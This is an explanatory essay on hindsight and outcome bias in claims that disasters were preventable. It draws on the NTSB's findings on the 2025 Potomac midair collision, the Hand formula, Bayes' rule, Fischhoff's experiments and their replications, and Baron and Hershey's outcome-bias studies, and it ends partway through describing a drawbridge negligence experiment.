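# Hindsight bias in judging that disasters were preventable with known precautions

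## What it means to say that a known precaution was ignored

On January 29, 2025, a US Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided over the Potomac River, about half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. Almost a year later, Jennifer Homendy, chair of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, told a public meeting, "This was 100% preventable." She added that no one had listened for years, as Skores and Muntean reported for CNN.

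A preventability claim asserts that people would have avoided a disaster if they had used a precaution known at the time. Officials, lawyers and journalists often make such claims after disasters, and both damages and new rules can depend on them. Everyone who makes one already knows how events turned out, and this knowledge tends to make a disaster look more foreseeable than it did to people in the months before it. That is a reason to take care with preventability claims but not to dismiss them, because sometimes people did have the remedy and left it unused.

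### Five statements in one

Anyone who says that people ignored a known precaution is asserting five things at once:

1. Someone knew of the hazard.
2. People could tell this warning apart from the others they were getting.
3. A working remedy existed.
4. The remedy was worth its cost, at the probability that the evidence then justified.
5. Using the remedy would have stopped this accident.

Each of the five needs its own evidence, and all of them have to hold for the same precaution, which is easy to forget when the claim is as broad as Homendy's. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* reports that the board approved 50 recommendations at that meeting. Some of them, such as quicker drug and alcohol testing of controllers after an accident, could not have kept the two aircraft apart.

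In the DCA midair collision, knowledge of the hazard is the easiest part to establish. The helicopter was flying down Route 4, a charted path that followed the east bank of the river under the approach to runway 33 and had a ceiling of 200 feet. A helicopter at that ceiling, directly over the shoreline, would have had about 75 feet of vertical clearance from a landing airplane. Homendy (2026) testified to a congressional committee, in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, that a working group of the tower's controllers proposed moving or eliminating that stretch of the route after a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area in 2013. The group raised the proposal again in later years. Members recalled getting no explanation from higher management at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) of why nothing happened.

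The Army, however, knew much less. Its brigade had no reports on file of near midair collisions around the airport and no program for analyzing flight data from its helicopters. The claim that "someone knew" is therefore weak unless it specifies who knew and whether that person could act on it. The controllers knew but could not move the route, while the FAA had the controllers' proposals and could move it.

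There is a decent case, based on years of records, that the warning was distinguishable. Between October 2021 and December 2024, airplanes and helicopters near the airport came within one nautical mile laterally and 400 feet vertically of each other about 390 times a month. In her testimony, Homendy treats these and other data as evidence of collision risk that the FAA failed to recognize. But she also notes that the industry had no standard measure of when two aircraft are "too close", which makes it hard to compare locations. Such comparisons matter because 390 a month sounds alarming to anyone who knows about the crash, but an official in 2023 needed the figure for similar airports to judge whether it was unusual.

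A hazard that stands out in a decade of data can still be nearly impossible for a controller to pick out in the last minute. On the night of the collision, an automatic conflict alert sounded in the tower shortly before the aircraft collided, and about six seconds later the controller asked the helicopter crew whether they had the jet in sight. Controllers said that they heard such alerts often, and the alarm was audible behind 18 of the controller's transmissions in the preceding half hour. Homendy cites an analysis of 607 such alerts by Allendoerfer and colleagues (2007) to support an estimate that 81 to 87 percent are nuisance alerts.

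Whether a remedy existed depends on which remedy one means. Closing the stretch of Route 4 was plainly feasible, since the FAA took it off the charts six weeks after the crash. ACAS Xr, collision-avoidance equipment designed for helicopters, cut the risk of a near midair collision by more than half in the NTSB's simulations, but it was still under development and not for sale. ADS-B In, which lets a cockpit receive the positions that other aircraft broadcast, is an intermediate case. The NTSB had long pressed the FAA to require it, but the NTSB's final accident report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), records that no certified ADS-B In product was approved for that type of jet at the time. An earlier mandate might have led to one, but this is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened had something been different, and it depends on more steps and is less certain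 than the claim that the route could have been closed.

The NTSB's *Deconflict Airplane and Helicopter Traffic* (2025), an urgent report from the March after the accident, gives the best evidence of how burdensome the precaution would have been. It recommended closing the stretch only while runway 33, or the same runway in the opposite direction, was in use. Runway 33 took about 4 percent of arrivals, so closures would have been infrequent. But police, the Coast Guard and flights that keep the government running in an emergency all relied on the route, and holding helicopters in place would have added to the controllers' workload, itself a risk. The NTSB therefore asked for an alternative route. It did not quantify any of these burdens, and it called the risk "intolerable" five weeks after 67 people had died, so its judgment does not settle what a careful official should have thought in 2019.

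The last statement is that the precaution would have stopped this accident. The helicopter's transponder was not broadcasting its position because its settings were wrong, which a check after installation should have caught. This was a known kind of fault with an available fix, but Homendy testified that the missing broadcast was found not to have contributed to the collision, because radar was tracking the helicopter anyway and the jet had no equipment to receive the signal. Keeping helicopters off Route 4 while jets landed on runway 33, however, would have removed this helicopter from this jet's path. So "100% preventable" is well supported if it refers to the route, with some room for argument about cost, but false if it refers to the transponder.

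### Hindsight bias and outcome bias

Hindsight bias and outcome bias can both distort a judgment of this kind, and people often confuse them. Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge an event as more probable, inevitable or foreseeable once one knows that it happened. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured it in experiments published from 1975 on. *Hindsight Bias*, a research review by Roese and Vohs (2012), separates three forms of it: misremembering one's own earlier prediction, believing that the event had to happen, and believing that one could have foreseen it. Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision as worse because it turned out badly, when the outcome gives no further information about how good the decision was.

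Roese and Vohs give an example of hindsight bias that can be extended to show how it differs from outcome bias. A manager hires someone with solid credentials and good references. The new employee does poorly and is gone within a year. Senior managers then reread the file, find "warning signs", and give the manager a bad evaluation. Suppose a fair reader of the file on the day of hiring would have put the chance of failure at 10 percent. If the senior managers now believe the file pointed to a 40 percent chance, they are showing hindsight bias. If they accept the 10 percent and agree that anyone would hire at those odds, but mark the manager down anyway because the hire failed, their estimate is sound and they are showing outcome bias.

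The remedies therefore differ. A written estimate from before the event can correct the reviewers' 40 percent, but it will not help with reviewers who never disputed the 10 percent. A biased judge can also still be right. If the file contained a letter from a former employer describing the same failures, the manager should have read it, whatever led the reviewers to look for it.

### Knowledge gaps and adoption failures

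When a disaster was avoidable in some sense, it still matters whether people lacked knowledge or failed to act on it. A knowledge gap is a failure that happened because nobody yet knew about the hazard or nobody knew a remedy that worked. An adoption failure happened because people knew both but did not use the remedy. The Potomac collision involved both kinds of failure. The unmoved route looks like an adoption failure. So does the system for spacing out arrivals, which the regional approach facility had in place for at least ten years, with trained controllers, but never switched on. The unfinished helicopter equipment is a knowledge gap.

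Some failures are hard to classify as either ignored precautions or gaps in knowledge. The Army crew probably saw an altitude about 100 feet lower than their true one, because several permitted errors in older barometric altimeters can add up. People in the industry knew those tolerances, and the chart showed the 200-foot ceiling. According to Homendy, neither the FAA nor the Army had noticed that the tolerances were incompatible with the ceiling. Of 523 helicopter flights analyzed on the northern part of Route 4, 260 went above the limit at some point. It would be a stretch to say that anyone ignored this hazard. It was strictly a gap in knowledge, though existing flight-track data could have closed it.

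The distinction affects what people learn from a disaster, because knowledge gaps and adoption failures need different remedies. Research, testing and better reporting close knowledge gaps. Fixing an adoption failure takes someone with the authority, money or incentive to use a precaution that already exists, and another study may only delay that. Mistaking either kind of failure for the other does harm, but hindsight bias mostly leads people to mistake knowledge gaps for adoption failures, because it makes the hazard look as if it must have been known. People then tighten enforcement of the old rules while the hazard remains poorly understood. Anyone who applies lessons from past accidents to artificial intelligence can make the same mistake.

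### The Hand formula

American negligence law has a standard way of framing whether a precaution was worth taking. It comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a federal appeals decision by the Second Circuit. In January 1944 the barge *Anna C*, loaded with flour, lay at a Manhattan pier with five other barges moored outside it. Men from a tug readjusted its lines, the lines failed, and all six barges drifted off. The *Anna C* struck a tanker, was holed by the tanker's propeller, and sank. Its bargee, the attendant responsible for looking after it, had gone ashore 21 hours earlier. The court had to decide whether his absence was the owner's fault.

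Judge Learned Hand answered with three quantities: the probability P that the barge would break away, the gravity L of the resulting injury, and the burden B of adequate precautions. The owner is liable if

B < P × L

The law requires a precaution when it costs less than the probability of the loss it guards against (P) multiplied by the size of that loss. Hand stressed that P varies with place and time, and is higher in a storm or a crowded harbor. In wartime New York, where barges were constantly being moved during the short January days, Hand held that it was fair to require a bargee to be aboard during working hours unless the bargee had an excuse.

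The court considered causation separately from cost, and its reasoning illustrates the fifth statement. A bargee on board would not have stopped the barges from breaking loose, because the men handling the lines would have ignored his protests. But he would have found the leak and called the nearby tugs, whose pumps could have kept the barge afloat. The owner could therefore recover in full for the damage from the collision with the tanker, but had to bear part of the damage from the sinking.

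The formula's result depends on which probability is used for P. *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995) explains that P must be the probability ex ante, judged from what the defendant should have known before the accident, although judges and juries always estimate it ex post. Suppose a precaution costs $2 million a year and would entirely remove the risk of a $500 million loss. (If it removed only half the risk, only half of P would count.) The formula requires the precaution once the yearly probability of the loss passes 1 in 250. If a fair estimate before the accident was 1 in 1,000, P × L is $500,000 and the owner may decline the precaution. If a jury that knows of the accident puts the probability at 1 in 100, P × L becomes $5 million and the same owner is negligent, even though the precaution's cost and effectiveness are unchanged.

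### Bayes' rule

The remaining question is how far a warning should move P. Here the commonest slip is to confuse two probabilities: the chance that a warning came first, given a disaster, and the chance of a disaster, given a warning. Bayes' rule connects them:

P(disaster | warning) = P(warning | disaster) × P(disaster) / P(warning)

Suppose there are 10,000 air routes, and 10 of them have a fatal collision in a given year. The base rate, which is how often the event happens among all comparable cases, is 0.1 percent. Suppose controllers had filed written complaints about 9 of those 10 routes and about 5 percent of the other 9,990, or roughly 500 routes. The complaints about those 500 routes were false alarms, meaning warnings that were not followed by the harm.

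An investigator who works back from the collisions finds that 90 percent were preceded by a complaint. But an official reviewing the same set of complaints before any collision has about 509 to consider, and only 9 of them, or 1.8 percent, will be followed by one.

The real counts near the Washington airport are similar. In a little over three years, the NTSB found 15,214 encounters within one nautical mile laterally and 400 feet vertically, including 85 within 1,500 feet and 200 feet. The collision happened the month after the count ended. In hindsight the record is full of close encounters, but a collision was very unlikely to follow from any one of them. The pattern along the whole route deserved attention more than any single encounter did.

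Even a low probability can justify a precaution, though. In the invented example, the complaint raises the probability from 0.1 to 1.8 percent. With the same $500 million loss, P × L in the Hand formula rises from $500,000 to nearly $9 million, well above the $2 million cost of the precaution. An official who had the complaint should have paid for the precaution, even though the complaint would probably have been a false alarm.

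## How knowing the outcome changes the judged probability

Baruch Fischhoff studied how outcome knowledge (knowing how events turned out) affects probability estimates like the P in the Hand formula, as part of his doctoral work at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975), the resulting paper, describes three experiments and is still the place to start.

### One passage, five groups

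In Experiment 1, students read a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know about. One passage described the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, which began in 1814, and included facts favoring each side. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they fought bravely on terrain that suited their raids. The older British commanders had learned to fight on the plains and could hardly find the enemy in the mountains. Other passages covered a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and two patients in psychotherapy. Each passage came with four possible outcomes.

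Fischhoff sorted the readers of each passage at random into five groups. One group read the passage alone. The other four read it with an extra sentence at the end, which reported one of the four outcomes as what had really happened. Each group got a different outcome, so three of the four were reading a false report. Everyone then estimated how probable each outcome had been in the light of the passage, with the four numbers adding up to 100 percent. In one run of the Gurkha passage, with 20 students to a group, the average estimates in percent were:

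| Outcome the group heard | British victory | Gurkha victory | Stalemate, no peace settlement | Stalemate, peace settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.8 | 21.3 | 32.3 | 12.3 |
| British victory | 57.2 | 14.3 | 15.3 | 13.4 |
| Gurkha victory | 30.3 | 38.4 | 20.4 | 10.5 |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 25.7 | 17.0 | 48.0 | 9.9 |
| Stalemate, peace settlement | 33.0 | 15.8 | 24.3 | 27.0 |

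Students who had heard no result gave the British a one-in-three chance of victory, while students who had heard that the British won put the chance at better than even. Each of the other outcomes also seemed more likely to people who believed it had happened, whether or not it had.

Two of the passages each went to two sets of students, which made six runs and 24 reported outcomes. Reporting an outcome raised its average judged probability in all 24 cases. The mean rise was 10.8 percentage points, and the largest was 23.4, for the British victory. The paper prints full figures for only four of the six runs. The rises in those four average about 13.5 points, so the rises in the other two must have averaged about 5.

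Fischhoff also expressed the change in odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not:

odds ratio = [p after / (1 − p after)] ÷ [p before / (1 − p before)]

Hearing of the British victory raised its odds from about 0.51 to about 1.34, a ratio of 2.6. Over the 24 outcomes, the ratio ranged from 1.2 to 3.5 and averaged 1.96. This rough doubling of the odds comes close to doubling the probability only when the probability is small. The less likely an outcome seemed to people who had not heard it, the more its odds rose. Only 2.1 percent of those who had heard an outcome gave it a probability of 100 percent.

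### The same facts, weighed differently

The students also rated, on a seven-point scale, how relevant each fact in the passage was to the outcome. These ratings changed too, and this may be the more important result for judgments about disasters.

One of the 12 facts in the Gurkha passage was that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. All the students read the same passage, but those who had heard no outcome rated this fact's relevance at 4.28 on average. Those who believed that the British had won rated it at 5.78, and those who believed that the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.11. Presumably, students who believed the British had won saw the reverses as the point where the officers learned how to win, while those who believed they had not saw them as a minor detail.

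Some changes in the ratings are harder to explain. Students who were told no outcome rated the small size of the Gurkha force the most relevant fact, at 6.00. Students who were told that the British had won rated it only 4.44, even though a small enemy force would help explain a British victory. Each group in that run had about 16 people, so some of this difference must be noise. Fischhoff found in all six runs that the judged relevance of a fact depended on which outcome people had heard, but this doesn't show that the ratings always moved in the direction a sensible explanation would need.

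Knowing the outcome makes it harder to judge whether people could have told the important warning apart from the rest. An investigator who rereads the files after an accident already knows what happened, and this affects which memos seem to matter. Lowering the final probability to allow for hindsight would not fix that, because the investigator would still be working from the wrong selection of memos.

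### Whether people notice

These changes in judgment are not necessarily mistakes. A student who learns that the British won has learned something about the British army, and might reasonably revise both the probability of a British victory and the relevance of the facts. Fischhoff granted this, and added that nobody can say what the correct probability of a single, unrepeated war would have been. The case for calling the effect a bias rests on how people judged the probability when they tried to ignore the outcome.

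In Experiment 2, 80 other students read the passages with an outcome attached, and Fischhoff asked them to answer as they would have if they had not known what happened. They mostly could not do this, and on average they rated the reported outcome 9.2 points higher than people who had not been told an outcome. The gap in Experiment 1 was 10.8 points, which was not significantly different statistically. The outcome also affected their relevance ratings. Students told to ignore a British victory thought they would have seen the importance of the sharp reverses in the passage anyway.

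Experiment 2 has two weaknesses. Fischhoff took the no-outcome figures from Experiment 1 instead of running a new group, so participants were not randomly assigned to the two conditions being compared. The Gurkha passage, the best-known part of the work, also gave weak results, and the overall effect came from the other three passages. Judged probabilities for the four reported Gurkha outcomes changed by +0.4, −1.8, −2.8 and +8.8 points, so three of them barely moved. Fischhoff attributed this to sampling error.

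In Experiment 3, 94 students guessed how other students, who had not known the outcome, had answered. Some of the guessers knew an outcome, and a comparison group did not. Those who knew one credited the other students with more foresight than the comparison group did in 14 of 16 cases, by 8.7 points on average. This task was much closer to real reviewing, since people on an accident board also know the outcome when they ask what a manager or a controller ought to have seen.

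Fischhoff concluded from these results that people either do not notice the effect of outcome knowledge or notice it but cannot undo it. The experiments do not show which. He favored the idea that people immediately and effortlessly absorb an outcome into everything else they know about an event, so they can no longer return to their earlier view. He also compared hindsight to solving a maze backwards from the exit, which hides the places where someone starting at the entrance could have got lost.

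### Memory, inevitability and foreseeability

The three experiments asked for probabilities, but Fischhoff also describes a study he ran with Ruth Beyth that tested memory. Just before President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, people estimated how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they tried to recall their own estimates. They remembered their estimates as higher than they had been for events they believed had happened, and as lower for events they believed had not.

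Later researchers began to separate misremembering a forecast from misjudging what the evidence supported. Blank, Nestler and colleagues (2008), in *How many hindsight biases are there?*, identified three biases, which Roese and Vohs later used too. Von der Beck (2018), in *I knew it all along*, illustrates them with road accidents. After a crash on an icy road, someone who had thought an accident unlikely may recall having thought it quite likely (memory distortion), feel that a crash was bound to happen (inevitability), or say, "I knew it was too dangerous to drive" (foreseeability).

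The components of hindsight bias can vary independently. In studies of political elections, Blank and colleagues found that memory distortion and impressions of foreseeability were essentially uncorrelated, usually differed in size and sometimes ran in opposite directions. Roese and Vohs see more of a connection. They arrange memory distortion, inevitability and foreseeability as levels, in which people who believe they could have foreseen an event also tend to believe it had to happen, but not the reverse. They call the evidence for this arrangement sparse.

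A claim that a disaster was preventable depends mainly on how foreseeable it was, while memory distortion is a problem for the interviews that investigators rely on. An engineer who remembers being very worried may have been only slightly worried at the time, so an old email is better evidence than the engineer's memory.

Foreseeability is also the component of hindsight bias most open to self-interest. Studies disagree about whether people show more or less hindsight bias after bad outcomes, and Roese and Vohs suggest that control may explain the conflict. People who had some control over a failure tend to say that they could never have seen it coming, which spares them blame, while bystanders tend to say that they knew it would happen, which flatters them. Supporters of Benjamin Netanyahu, for example, showed more hindsight bias after his election defeat in 1999 than his opponents did.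 If this is right, the officials responsible and the public will disagree after a disaster about how foreseeable it was, and both may be sincere. Hindsight may therefore not always push testimony toward "we should have known".

### Causal model theory

Causal model theory is the most developed explanation, for events of this kind, of why a reported outcome would change the relevance of a fact about British officers. In *Cognitive process models of hindsight bias*, Blank and Nestler gave that name to a synthesis of ideas from several earlier researchers. In *Hindsight bias and causal attribution*, Nestler, Blank and von Collani (2008) used the theory to explain why past events look inevitable.

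According to von der Beck, hindsight bias starts when people learn of an outcome and look for its causes because they want to understand what happened. With the outcome in mind, they think first of facts that could have led to it, and give those facts more weight than facts that pointed to other outcomes. Their explanation therefore leads to the outcome they already know. They do not notice how they built this explanation, so they mistake its smoothness for a property of the event, and the event comes to seem predictable.

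Roese and Vohs also cite the psychologist Robyn Dawes's point that people looking ahead can appreciate that many causes may combine to produce many different results. When people look back, they focus on the one result that occurred and ask what led to it, so they overlook the other results that the same causes could have produced. A reviewer who asks "what led to this collision?" is considering only one of those possible results.

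Hindsight bias disappears when people cannot find an explanation for the outcome, as the theory predicts. Wasserman, Lempert and Hastie (1991) repeated Fischhoff's type of experiment but added a sentence suggesting that chance had decided the outcome, such as an unexpected downpour in the dry season that changed the fight, and the bias went away. In later experiments with stories of only a sentence or two, knowing who won a battle made no reliable difference to the judged probability when nothing in the story explained the win. When the only useful fact favored the losing side, people who knew the result rated it as less likely than people who did not.

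A shocking event can at first keep people from feeling that they knew it all along. But Roese and Vohs report that surprising outcomes can also increase the bias if people find an explanation that resolves the surprise. So a disaster may look less foreseeable on the first day, when nobody can account for it, than a year later, when people have an explanation from an official report.

Hindsight can make a disaster seem both inevitable and preventable, because people often conclude that it had to happen given what someone failed to do. Roese and Vohs distinguish between merely imagining a different result, which tends to weaken hindsight bias, and imagining a different result that follows from a particular change, as in "if she had trained harder, she would have won". The second kind of counterfactual can strengthen the bias because it gives people a satisfying cause.

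In *Hindsight Bias and the Activation of Counterfactual Mind-Sets*, Nestler and von Collani (2008) had some participants unscramble sentences before reading about an event. The sentences did not mention the event, but they included conditional counterfactuals ("if only" statements). These participants judged the outcome more inevitable than people who had not done the exercise did, apparently because they saw the suspected cause as stronger. A preventability claim is itself a conditional counterfactual, such as "if the FAA had moved the route, the aircraft would not have collided." Stating the claim may therefore make the collision look more predictable than it was, even if the claim is true.

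Causal model theory does little to explain why people who guessed the height of the Eiffel Tower later misremember their guess as nearly right, and Blank, Musch and Pohl (2007), in *On Being Wise after the Event*, concluded that no single theory explains all forms of hindsight bias. For accidents, though, it fits better than the other theories, because the purpose of an inquiry is to find causes.

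### How large the effect is

The average effect of hindsight bias is not large, although it is one of the most heavily studied findings in research on judgment and has a reputation as one of the strongest. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The Hindsight Bias*, pooled 122 studies and found an average correlation of r = .17 between knowing an outcome and judging it more probable. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, pooled 95 studies and found d = .39, with a 95 percent confidence interval of .36 to .42. Here d is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, the typical spread of individual answers. A correlation of .17 converts to a d of about .35 when the groups are of equal size, so the two reviews roughly agree.

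If estimates follow a bell curve, a d of .39 means that about 65 percent of people who know the outcome give it a higher probability than the average person who does not. With no bias, the figure would be 50 percent. In Fischhoff's first experiment, it was slightly over 70 percent.

The figure for disasters probably differs from .39, but it is hard to say in which direction. Guilbault and colleagues found larger effects for almanac questions than for real events and case histories, and larger effects for neutral outcomes than for good or bad ones. A plane crash is a real event and a bad outcome, so both findings suggest a smaller figure. Of the 95 studies, 83 had been published, and journals have tended to prefer positive results, which also suggests a smaller figure. But a student in an experiment spends half an hour or less on a passage, while an investigator may spend a year building an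 explanation, and causal model theory implies that a better explanation should produce a bigger bias.

Results vary more between the replications than between the meta-analytic averages. Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated Fischhoff's Experiment 2 very closely with 890 people and found an average d of .60, well above the figure from the meta-analyses. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *A Preregistered Replication Study of Fischhoff (1975)*, repeated the same experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference between judgments made with and without knowledge of the outcome. Their exploratory analysis of all the comparisons combined gave a d of .12.

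Sample size does not explain the Brazilian failure very well. If the 431 people were divided evenly among five groups, one given no outcome and four given one, each group would have about 86. A comparison between two groups of that size would detect an effect of d = .39 about 72 percent of the time, and an effect as large as Chen's (d = .60) about 98 percent of the time. The Brazilian result is therefore compatible with a modest bias that some comparisons missed by chance, but hardly with a d of .60 in that population. A translated passage about a colonial war may also give readers less to build an explanation from, although this is a guess. Fischhoff's own Gurkha results in Experiment 2 show how much the effect can depend on the material.

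FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one successful replication of Fischhoff's experiment and two failures. The two failures, by Seda and colleagues and by Pinto (2024), are probably reports of one project, since both combined the experiment with a look at depressive symptoms and their results are described in almost the same words. That leaves a large success and a smaller failure, in addition to a long earlier literature that mostly finds the effect.

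Researchers who have studied hindsight bias for decades now disagree about how general it is. In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), a retrospective on the original paper, Fischhoff maintains that the bias occurs in many experimental and real-world settings. He worries that it hinders learning, because people who do not realize how much an event has changed their view will remember a past with few surprises and be badly prepared for the next one.

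Hartmut Blank, who helped to separate the three components of hindsight bias, has become more doubtful about how general the bias is. In *Preregistration and hindsight bias*, Blank, Bernstein and colleagues tested the common belief that writing down predictions in advance keeps scientists from finding their results obvious afterward. Among 351 people presenting posters at conferences, preregistration had no relation to how expected the results seemed (r = −.01). Rubin, in *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias*, quotes the team's conclusion that the generality of hindsight bias "has been overestimated". The study bears only loosely on disasters, because it relied on scientists' reports about their own work, and none of them had to reconstruct what a stranger could have known before an accident. But it is a good reason not to assume that every retrospective judgment shows the bias.

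### Small shifts near a threshold

An average effect of this size can matter a great deal or not at all, depending on how close the case is. A reviewer deciding whether a risk was high enough to require a precaution compares an estimate with a threshold. If reviewers' estimates follow a bell curve and the threshold equals the average estimate of people who do not know the outcome, half of the reviewers without that knowledge would say the risk was high enough. If knowing the outcome raises every estimate by .39 standard deviations, the share becomes 65 percent, so about 15 reviewers in 100 change their verdict.

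On a board of five that decides by majority, the same shift raises the chance of an adverse finding from 50 to about 76 percent if the members judge independently. Real members don't, because they read the same report and talk to each other. Judging as a group doesn't protect them from the bias, though, since von der Beck cites research in which groups showed at least as much hindsight bias as individuals.

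Knowing the outcome changes fewer verdicts when the threshold is far from the average estimate. If the threshold is two standard deviations above the average, the share of reviewers who find the risk high enough to require the precaution rises from about 2 percent to about 5 percent, so nearly all of them still find that it was not required.

Under the Hand formula, doubling the odds also changes the verdict only when the fair estimate was already close to the threshold. In the earlier example, the threshold was a yearly probability of 1 in 250. If a fair estimate beforehand was 1 in 400, doubling the odds brings it to about 1 in 200, and a careful owner is judged negligent. If the fair estimate was 1 in 1,000, doubling the odds gives only 1 in 500, and the owner is still not judged negligent. The imagined jury that went from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 raised the odds tenfold, far more than any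 increase Fischhoff measured.

The odds would have to rise fourfold to get from 1 in 1,000 to the threshold, and the largest rise in Fischhoff's data was 3.5-fold. His students raised the odds most for the outcomes that had seemed least likely, so a fourfold rise for a rare disaster is quite possible. But the least likely outcome in his experiments had an average probability of 6.3 percent beforehand, more than 60 times the risk in this example, so extending the trend that far would be rash.

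## How a bad outcome changes the verdict on a decision

In a real inquiry, outcome bias (judging a sound decision more harshly because it ended badly) is hard to separate from hindsight bias, because both come from knowing the outcome and both make the decision look worse. Separating them requires an experiment in which everyone knows the odds. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) reports five experiments that controlled what people knew about the odds.

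### The same operation, rated twice

In the first experiment, 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania read short medical cases. One concerned a 55-year-old man whose chest pain had forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of people who have the operation die from it. His physician decided to go ahead. In one version the operation succeeded, and in another the man died. The students rated the decision from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite decision would be inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). The instructions reminded them to judge the thinking behind the decision. The average rating was 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died.

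In real life, a death may be a sign that the physician overlooked something. In this study, the students had all the information that the physician had, so the death gave them no further evidence about the quality of the decision. Across seven matched pairs of cases, good results raised the average rating by 0.70 points. Each student saw both versions of every case, spaced well apart, and many said they remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. Even so, they rated the successful version higher in 44 percent of pairs and the failed version higher in only 9 percent.

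Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people whom they recruited online, after publicly registering their hypotheses and analysis. Each person saw only one version, as a real reviewer would. The average ratings in the two studies were:

| Who decided | Study | Operation succeeded | Operation failed |
|---|---|---|---|
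| Physician | Baron and Hershey | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Physician | Aiyer and colleagues | 1.81 | 0.45 |
| Patient | Baron and Hershey | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Patient | Aiyer and colleagues | 1.76 | 0.90 |

In the replication, the gap was d = 1.10 when the physician decided and d = 0.77 when the patient did. Both effects are large, but they can't be compared directly with the average of .39 for hindsight bias because they compare judgments after a good outcome with judgments after a bad one. Neither study had a group that heard no result, so blame for the death can't be separated from credit for the success. The replication also used a single scenario, with a death rate that Baron and Hershey had picked to make the choice feel difficult. FORRT's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, an entry in the same online atlas of replications, lists no other attempt.

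In the replication, the average rating of the physician's decision fell from nearly "correct, all things considered" to just above zero when the operation failed, meaning that raters thought the decision only slightly better than its opposite.

Whether all of this is bias is also debatable. Baron and Hershey asked eight of their students whether outcomes ought to count, and seven said no. Those seven showed the effect anyway, including some who were sure they had ignored the result. In the replication, only 44 people said the outcome should not count, and the average answer was well over 4 on a five-point scale from "definitely not" to "definitely yes". Most of these raters thought the outcome should count, so letting it affect their ratings was consistent with their own standard. Perhaps they took "evaluate the decision" to include how it went. But the 44 who said the outcome should not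 count also rated the successful decision higher (d = 0.64, with a 95 percent interval of 0.21 to 1.08), so different readings of the question can't be the whole explanation.

### Gambles and an unused test

Readers of medical cases may suspect that the physician knew more than the text mentions. Baron and Hershey therefore turned to bets settled by a fair roulette wheel. A man could take $200 or gamble on an 80 percent chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, raters gave his decision to gamble 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost.

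They also considered what he had missed. When he took the sure $200, they rated his choice 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. An accident reviewer similarly compares what people did with how an unused precaution would have turned out.

Another case in the second experiment is closer to a claim that a disaster was preventable. A woman had a 5 percent chance of a cancer, and she and her physician had agreed to treat it immediately only if the chance was at least 20 percent. An X-ray would detect 80 percent of cancers but would also give a positive result for 20 percent of women without one. By Bayes' rule, a positive result would have raised her chance of cancer to only about 17 percent. The physician was right to skip the X-ray because it had costs and dangers and could not have changed the decision about treatment.

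Raters in the second experiment gave the decision to skip the pointless test −1.0 when the woman turned out to be healthy and −9.3 when she had cancer. In the fourth experiment, other students rated the same case −10.5 and −11.0, disapproving of the decision almost equally whatever the outcome. A physician who ordered the test was rated 11.2 in the second experiment and 13.4 in the fourth, even when it missed the cancer. In both experiments, the preference for testing was considerably larger than the effect of the outcome. Some of the criticism that people receive for leaving out a precaution may therefore come from a general liking for precautions, and hiding the outcome from reviewers would not remove that criticism.

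Baron and Hershey could explain only part of the outcome effect. They suspected that a death draws attention to the arguments against operating, much as Fischhoff's students gave more weight to facts that fitted the ending they had heard. Ratings of the arguments changed this way when a physician chose surgery, but not when the patient chose it or when the decision concerned a test. People may also overextend the usually reliable rule that bad results are a sign of bad decisions. Some participants also seemed to treat luck as a personal trait. One wrote that a good outcome showed the physician "has good luck with his decisions".

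The fifth experiment tested whether people would reward luck even when the unlucky person had chosen better. Students imagined that a classmate was picking card decks on behalf of both of them, with $20 for each if the card was red. One deck was half red and the other had an unknown mix. Drawing red from the unknown deck was a reason to stay with it, and drawing black was a reason to switch. In every version the classmate switched decks, and the second card was the same color as the first. When the unknown deck came first, the classmate who lost had therefore chosen better than the one who won. Yet 12 of 29 students became less willing to let the loser decide for them again, and 3 became more willing. Thirteen became more willing to let the winner decide again, and 1 became less willing.

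### The drawbridge

Kamin and Rachlinski asked people to decide whether someone should have paid for a precaution, which was not part of the experiments above. They modeled their story on a well-known flood case, *Petition of Kinsman Transit Co.* (1964). Seventy-six Stanford undergraduates listened to a roughly 30-minute tape, with slides, about a fictional drawbridge in Duluth. The city had an operator on the bridge whenever boats were using the river. The question was whether to keep one there through the winter, when the river usually froze, in case ice or debris lodged under the bridge and dammed the water.

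One group heard the evidence presented as a hearing of the city's planning committee, before anything had happened. The other two groups heard it presented as a trial, after the city had declined to hire the operator. In the bridge's first winter, a barge had broken loose and jammed under the bridge with a mass of ice, flooding a bakery, which sued. In both versions, the same six witnesses testified in the same order, read by the same actors.

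In every version, the operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would cause $1,000,000 of damage. The instructions applied the Hand formula, so participants had to estimate only the yearly probability of a preventable flood. If they put it above 10 percent, they had to hire the operator or hold the city liable. Otherwise, they had to decide against hiring or liability. The trial groups were also instructed to judge the probability from what the city could have known when it decided.

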